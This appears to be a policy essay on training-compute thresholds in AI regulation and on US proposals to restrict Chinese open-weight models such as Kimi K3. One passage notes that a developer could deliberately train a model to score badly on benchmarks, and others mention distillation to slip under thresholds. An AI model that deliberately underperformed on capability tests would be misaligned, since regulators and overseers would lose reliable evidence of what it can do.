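None of these models comes near 10^26 operations. Kimi K3 would fall below the European threshold only if Moonshot trained it on fewer than 16 trillion tokens. It would exceed the American threshold only if Moonshot used more than 160 trillion tokens, or if post-training took over four times as much compute as pretraining.

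Whether DeepSeek V4-Pro exceeds the threshold could depend on how its training compute is estimated. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they reached. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and recommend taking their geometric mean. If the hardware estimate for V4-Pro were 1.4 times the one in the table, the mean would be 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

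Open weights make it easier to check whether a model crosses a training-compute threshold. Anyone who has the file can count the parameters, so a regulator needs only the number of tokens from the developer. Sometimes a rough estimate of that number is enough. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, has 8 or 16 billion active parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Even at the higher figure, pretraining would have needed 104 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 floating-point operations.

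### How capable models end up below the line

V4.1-Flash also illustrates the main complaint about thresholds. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model performed about as well as the base model of V4-Pro, which came out five months earlier and uses at least three times as many parameters per token. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better training data. A law based on training compute would treat the two models differently, even though these tests show similar capabilities.

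Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in a 2024 paper. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). She argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her paper into advice for policymakers. Supporters of regulating compute had already seen part of the problem in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which warned that better hardware and software would gradually erode such rules.

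**Distillation** is another way under the line. Suppose a company has trained a large model with 200 billion active parameters, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It then pretrains a small one with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^24. Finally the large model writes 100 billion tokens of answers and the small one trains on them. The writing takes 4 × 10^22 FLOP and the extra training 1.8 × 10^22, so the small model's total is still only about 3.7 × 10^24. (All these figures are invented.)

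Under the rules that Erben and colleagues propose, the compute used to train a large model would not count towards the total for a small model trained on its answers. Only the compute used to generate those answers could count, unless they formed a dataset that other models could reuse. The AI Act's recitals, however, list synthetic data generation among the activities that add to training compute.

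Adding the teacher model's training compute to the student's would exaggerate what the student can do, because a student is usually weaker than its teacher. A laboratory that distils a competitor's closed model also has no way of knowing how much compute was used to train it.

Heavy inference can have a similar effect. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold might match one above it if users let it reason for longer or make many attempts. But a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. The paper suggests adding a second, lower threshold, but identifies serious problems with counting inference compute itself, because the total would depend on how each person uses the model.

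Inference can also take very little compute. The user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200s got 147 tokens a second. A year at that rate takes about 10^21 FLOP, one twenty-thousandth of the model's estimated training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A compute limit low enough to catch a small group of hackers would therefore also catch many ordinary businesses.

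### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler treat a compute threshold as an initial filter for choosing which models regulators should examine, not as a measure of danger. They think capability tests should then take over. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. On this view, Hooker's examples of strong small models show that the filter is imperfect, which its supporters already accept. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also accepts much of the criticism, but still considers thresholds useful because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

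The AI Act lets regulators correct for models that its compute threshold wrongly includes or misses. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", according to Pinsent Masons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) urges the Commission to consider doing so for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with only 10^24 FLOP.

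Designation works less well for open weights, because the Commission may not notice a small model's abilities until people have already downloaded it.

In response to Hooker, Erben and colleagues propose using the threshold only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and leaving risky smaller ones to designation. They say thresholds would become useless if companies stopped training new base models and instead improved existing ones with post-training that takes little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

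One estimate put post-training at about 20% of the compute used for DeepSeek's R1, but DeepSeek's later figures put the added training lower, at 5.5% of the base model's chip-hours. Post-training has since come to use much more compute, as Cursor's Composer models show. A threshold that counts all training compute will include this increase, at least when one company does all the training.

### Raising the line or lowering it

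The Commission has a legal duty to update the threshold when necessary, but whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. The threshold has to fall as methods improve if it is meant to catch every model with a certain level of capability. To catch only the leading models, it has to rise with the size of their training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The table shows where a threshold of 10^25 from the end of 2023 would be three years later.

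| Purpose | Assumption | Threshold at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch the same capability | Compute needed falls threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Catch the same capability | Compute needed falls tenfold a year | 10^22 FLOP |
| Catch the leaders | Largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year | 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover models that cost about $14,000 to train, which would be too many for anyone to review. Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that keeps pace with the most advanced models. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, because the current one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

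Even a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might not keep the number of covered models small for long. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Such forecasts are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for 2025 and 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming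 test* (2026), expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would put every model in the earlier table below it. If Kimi K3's licence qualified for the open-source exemption, Moonshot would then have to provide little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data. The Commission could still designate the model individually, but designation relies on the criteria for systemic risk, and the same note reportedly gave work on those criteria low priority.

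### Other measures

Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations used in training for improvements in methods. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2026. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2023, the training run is equivalent to about 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods. If they have improved tenfold a year, it is equivalent to 4 × 10^27. To set a threshold in effective compute, regulators would need to agree on a rate of improvement that researchers can't estimate precisely.

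Benchmark scores measure capability more directly than training compute does, but they depend on how the prompts are worded and usually cover narrow fields. A developer could also deliberately train a model to score badly. Open weights help a little, because a regulator can run its own tests without the developer's cooperation. But it can do so only after the weights are published, whereas it can use planned training compute as a warning before training starts.

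Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes counting a model's users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This measure would work better for a popular chatbot than for an open-weight model, whose developer can't see how many people are running copies. It would also miss the danger from a model that only a few attackers use.

### Two different failures

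A training-compute threshold can miss a dangerous model, or it can cover the model's developer but not its users. Kimi K3 may be an example of both. It is probably below California's threshold. It is probably above the EU's, but Moonshot's duties under EU law don't bind the people who download the model.

An efficient, distilled or highly specialised model can be dangerous even if it falls below a training-compute threshold, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Open release makes such models more common, since anyone can improve a published base model or distil it unobserved. Lower thresholds, capability tests and designation can all help catch these models.

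Open weights do cause the second failure, and changing the threshold would not fix it. If the EU lowered its threshold to 10^24, DeepSeek and Arcee would have to meet more requirements before their next releases, but people who had already downloaded V3 or Trinity could keep using them.

Regulators can still influence the decision to publish a model's weights. Tse and colleagues propose judging an open-weight model by the strongest capabilities a well-resourced team could get from it through fine-tuning. They would also base the level of scrutiny on the model's distance from the closed frontier, with outside audits for models that surpass it and simplified evaluation for those well below. Basing scrutiny on that distance is risky if a model some way behind the frontier can already do serious harm, as GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox suggest. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, was more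 cautious with GLM-5.3 than the lightest level of scrutiny would suggest. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

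## Proposals to restrict foreign open models at home

The American government can try to keep Americans from using Moonshot's models, though it can't stop the company from publishing them. Since January 2025, members of Congress and officials have proposed measures ranging from prison sentences for importers to a notice on a company's website. By early December 2026, binding restrictions on using Chinese models applied only to government bodies and their suppliers, so any other American company could still download Kimi K3 and build on it.

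### Import bans and sanctions

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the strictest proposal on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban imports of Chinese AI technology and intellectual property, starting 180 days after it became law. Its penalties come from export control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations. The bill sets a separate $100 million fine for companies that do AI research with or for Chinese institutions, which TechInformed (2025) wrongly reported as a penalty for downloading a model.

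The ban would cover more than models. The bill's definitions include circuit boards and hard drives made for AI, and any copyrighted work that could contribute to AI capabilities. Read literally, the bill would forbid Americans to download DeepSeek's technical report on V3. Yet it doesn't define importing, so it is unclear whether someone who copied V3 from an American server would break the law. It also doesn't forbid using a copy that was already in the country. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and wtfvote.us' tracking page *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since.

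Some proposals would sanction developers rather than restrict their model files. In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed that the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly distil American models. Penalties could include placement on the Entity List and sanctions under the president's emergency economic powers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). A Senate bill with the same purpose has been with the Banking Committee since 5 August, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)* (2026).

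Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that both kinds of penalty were "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. By mid-November the administration had not punished any Chinese developer in this way, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times.

Adding a developer to the Entity List would not stop Americans from downloading its models, as Z.ai's case shows. Financial sanctions would affect some American users. Moonshot asks for a share of revenue from companies that sell access to its models, according to Tech Policy Press. If sanctions made those payments illegal, American hosts would have to stop offering the models or break Moonshot's terms. A company that runs Kimi K3 only for its own staff might not be affected.

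### Bans on particular models and rules for hosts

The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that in July 2026 the White House preferred banning particular models on national security grounds to banning all Chinese ones. It adds that even Kimi K3 was far behind the leading Western models at cyberattacks. A selective ban would not affect most users. But officials would normally have to test a model before banning it, and people could download it in the meantime.

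Another option was an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarises an Axios report, the Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models in supply chains by the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. The release of Kimi K3 and White House staff changes later strengthened supporters of restrictions.

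Rules for companies that host foreign open models would affect many businesses without requiring searches of private servers. Few companies own the 16 H200s needed to run a copy of Kimi K3, so most would rent access to a hosted copy. The rules would not cover companies with enough chips to run their own.

### What governments have banned for themselves

The first federal bills on government use came soon after DeepSeek released R1. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a bill from 7 February 2025 that would ban DeepSeek from government devices. In June 2025 other lawmakers proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would also create a register of AI systems from hostile countries, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. The Commerce Department, the Navy and several states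 restricted DeepSeek without waiting for Congress. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* lists New York, Tennessee and Virginia among those states.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a broader order on 24 July 2026 and published it in October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) explains that the order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's models. Agencies can request exceptions, and DHS will review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order doesn't apply to national security systems, which other officials oversee.

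The order names only DeepSeek, but Reuters had reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. On 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published 12 recommendations, some of which would cover other Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the two chairmen want to ban Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work. They also want to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

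### Warnings, disclosure and American alternatives

Official warnings put pressure on companies without binding them. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory did not require anyone to stop using these developers' models, but a bank's lawyers would probably read it before approving one.

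Reuters reported on 18 November that the administration was considering a plan to make companies that use Chinese models disclose this on their websites. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule. The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. Airbnb, one of the companies the plan would cover, said it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through American providers. *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an industry analyst who said that political pressure would override commercial considerations.

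The mildest proposal would promote American open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. The office of its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans, says the Commerce Department would compare foreign adversaries' models with American open models on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. The department would also have to publicise the risks of the foreign models. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* calls this a double standard. Bessent told Congress the same month that developing more American open models was key to competing with China, according to Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*.

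The original argument against open release also applies to this approach. An American open model good enough to replace Kimi in American companies would also be free for Moonshot and the Chinese army to use. If it were much better than Kimi, it would weaken the chip controls.

All the pending bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. In November, members of both parties were more interested in stricter chip controls, which they wanted to add to the annual defence bill.

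### The dispute of July 2026

Most of these ideas became prominent in the two weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. He also warned of "full AI communism", in which the state would provide AI. On 22 July, within hours of the White House accusing Moonshot of distillation, Bessent said open source was "not open season on American IP".

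Businesses that use open models objected the same day. In a letter quoted by the Atlantic Council, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies said that a ban would act as a "tax on intelligence" for American startups. Nearly half of the founders in Y Combinator's network who answered a survey used open-weight models in their products. The open letter from Microsoft, Nvidia and others followed two days later. Many of its signatories have a commercial interest in open models, including Microsoft and Google, which sell access to them.

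Truth on the Market answers Ball that customers will keep paying for frontier models if those models are better, so free substitutes pose little threat to investment. This ignores how soon a free equivalent appears. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a company spends $5 billion on a model and earns $1 billion a month from it until then. It makes a profit if the equivalent takes eight months to appear and a loss if it takes four, even though customers value the model equally in both cases. Ball's concern is therefore reasonable, but it applies equally to American open models.

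The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop closed models, were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI later signed the second letter. In public, Anthropic opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted to stop Chinese companies from distilling American ones. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that this would lead to a ban on Chinese models based on unproven accusations. Anthropic's statement doesn't imply such a ban, since a company can block distillation without one.

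Ball also predicted that the government would create just enough "regulatory risk" to make heavily regulated companies avoid Chinese models, but not so much that large cloud companies would stop hosting them, since startups would then turn to "sketchier providers". An unnamed source told Axios much the same, describing a slower and more durable approach based on procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure. The next four months fit this prediction well. The government issued a purchasing ban and a warning and discussed a disclosure rule, but did not forbid any private company to use a model.

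### Five aims, and whether a ban on downloads serves them

Supporters of restrictions want to solve several different problems, and a ban on downloading Chinese weights would help with some much more than others.

**Security flaws.** Much of DHS's case against DeepSeek concerns its app, which collects personal data and sends it to servers in China. A company that runs the weights on its own machines avoids this problem. The model itself could still behave badly in some situations, and a ban would remove that risk. But Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the committees' account of such risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' outputs as untrusted and accepts only secure file formats. Some older formats can hide a program that runs when someone loads the model.

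The committees compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American networks installed and later had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. A ban now would keep American dependence on Chinese models from growing. The comparison is imperfect, because companies can keep using downloaded weights without updates or repairs from China. If Beijing withheld new models, they would lose only the later versions. A ban would cut off those versions immediately, whereas Beijing might never withhold them.

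A ban would best serve the aim of recovering revenue that American companies lose to Chinese models. On OpenRouter, 60% of American token requests went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese, and a ban would push many of those customers towards American companies. These customers would pay more, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to the committees. At that extreme, a company that spends $100,000 a year on Chinese models would need $3 million to buy the same number of tokens, though a better model may use fewer tokens for the same task. American companies that host Chinese models would also lose business.

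Banning downloads would be a weak punishment for distillation, because a free download earns the developer nothing directly. Moonshot would lose its share of American hosts' revenue, but sanctions could do that without a ban. Blocking the distillation itself would hurt developers more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that this would soon affect some Chinese laboratories' post-training (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

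**Misuse.** An American ban would not stop criminals abroad from downloading a Chinese model and attacking an American hospital with it, and criminals in the United States would probably ignore the ban. The hospital's security team would comply and lose a tool like the one Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on its systems.

A proposal in Just Security would allow any sufficiently capable model onto the American market if it passes tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks. China already requires government approval before a company can offer a model to the public there. Testing would address misuse and security flaws more directly than a ban based on nationality. But the proposal also relies on withdrawing a model if later tests find a problem, which works for hosted models but not for downloaded copies.

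### The rival still has the model

Hawley's office described the purpose of his bill in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* as "cutting China off from American ingenuity". The bill's bans on exports and joint research might do that, but its import ban would instead cut Americans off from Chinese work.

If Congress banned Kimi K3, China would not lose any compute or capability. Moonshot would still have the weights and the chips to run them, as would the Chinese companies and military units that already use the model. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) makes this point by quoting the economist Henry George, who said that trade protection does to a country in peacetime what its enemies try to do in war.

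Under domestic restrictions, Moonshot would indirectly have less revenue to spend on its next model and would no longer learn from the improvements that American users publish. Both effects are probably small compared with those of chip controls. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could take more than a year each if it lost all its overseas computing power.

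The first signs of such a delay are hard to interpret. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it was behind schedule and might not appear until early 2027 or later. The rule on remote access had taken effect only a week before the report, so it probably did not cause the whole delay.

### Legal obstacles to a ban

Free speech law is an obstacle to any ban on downloading weights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. If weights count as speech, which courts have not settled, Americans may have a similar right to receive them. But in January 2025 the court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, mainly because the app could give Beijing data about 170 million Americans. That reasoning would support a ban on Moonshot's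 app better than a ban on its weights, because a copy of Kimi K3 running on a computer in the United States doesn't send data to Beijing.

A second problem for a president acting without Congress is that most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which does not let the president ban imports of "informational materials" such as publications, films and recordings, whatever their format. Truth on the Market notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Open model weights resemble a publication because anyone can copy and study them, but people use them more like a machine, and it is unclear which comparison a court would choose. Congress could avoid the question with a new law, but that law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

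The government's powers over supply chains are also narrower than they seem. The 2018 law that DHS used against DeepSeek covers federal purchases. Its rules, published in the eCFR, don't require anyone outside the federal government except contractors and subcontractors to remove a product. The Commerce Department has a broader power over foreign technology, which it used in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling and updating its antivirus software in the United States. Customers could legally keep the software they had, but it soon became useless without updates, whereas a downloaded model would keep working. This power also rests on IEEPA, so the exemption for informational materials may limit it.

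Just Security suggests that an American developer that accuses a Chinese one of theft should go to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property. This might work for a physical product, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission has no power over digital files sent over the internet. The files in that case were computer models of patients' teeth, and a file of weights would probably be treated the same way. A developer could still sue for theft of trade secrets in an ordinary court.

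### Copies, mirrors and models built on Chinese ones

Kimi K3 fits on a two-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. If Hugging Face had to remove it, people could get it from sites in other countries or from one another. A host can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. Someone who has the weights of two models can often tell that one is a fine-tuned version of the other, because most of the weights are still close. Outsiders can't make that comparison when a company lets customers see only the model's answers. A model distilled from Kimi's answers may not share any weights with it.

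Cursor's Composer 2.5, an American model built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how hard it would be to decide which models are Chinese. Export law handles mixed products by percentage, and a foreign product usually comes under American rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. The Chinese share of Composer 2.5 is about 15% by training compute but close to 100% by origin, because nearly every weight started from a value that Moonshot had trained.

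The proposals would affect Composer 2.5 very differently:

| Measure | Effect on Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|
| Hawley's import ban | Probably none, if Cursor's copy of the Kimi weights was already in the country; Cursor could not import a newer Kimi |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Cursor could not pay Moonshot, but could probably keep the model |
| A ban on Kimi K2.5 by name | Depends on whether the ban covers models built on it |
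| The DeepSeek order | None, because the order doesn't name Moonshot |
| The same order for Moonshot | Civilian agencies would have to remove it |
| Disclosure | Cursor would probably have to name Kimi on its website |

Meta supplied nearly all the compute used to train DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 70B, but the DHS order treats the model as a DeepSeek product. Agencies therefore can't use it, though they can use Meta's original.

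The Atlantic Council also raises the case of an improved Chinese model hosted in Europe. An American customer would receive only the model's answers, so the weights would never enter the United States. Americans could easily avoid a ban on downloads alone this way. To prevent that, the government would also have to regulate their use of foreign online services.

### If Beijing closes its models first

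The Chinese government could do more to keep Chinese models from Americans than Congress can. It has discussed export controls on both open and closed models with Chinese developers, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials had not settled the scope, and the limits might apply only to future models. Controls on open weights would in effect forbid publishing them, since a developer can't keep foreigners from copying a file on a public website.

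The table compares what would happen to the next Kimi model under three kinds of control, assuming that people obey them.

| Control | Users in China | Users in the United States | Users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ban on downloads | Get it on release | Don't get it | Get it on release |
| Chinese ban on publishing weights | Can get it through Moonshot's service | Don't get the weights | Don't get the weights |
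| Tighter American chip controls | Get it later | Get it later | Get it later |

A Chinese ban on releasing model weights would be the most effective of these measures against misuse, because it would also keep the weights from attackers in other countries. It might be the worst for limiting Chinese power, since China would keep its best models to itself. American companies could keep using the versions they had already downloaded.

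So far Beijing has let the releases continue. But in his July speech, President Xi both endorsed open source and called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Tech Policy Press concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance openness and control, and that officials will probably intervene only when the security risks clearly outweigh the economic and political benefits. Because American models are usually ahead, Chinese officials can see what goes wrong in the United States before a Chinese model reaches the same level.

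Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said that China will have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. The American government had to accept this a few months earlier with Anthropic's Mythos.

Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba probably kept its best Qwen 3.6 model closed to attract customers to its cloud business. It went back to publishing the weights of its best models with Qwen 3.8, but now asks outside hosts for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot does.
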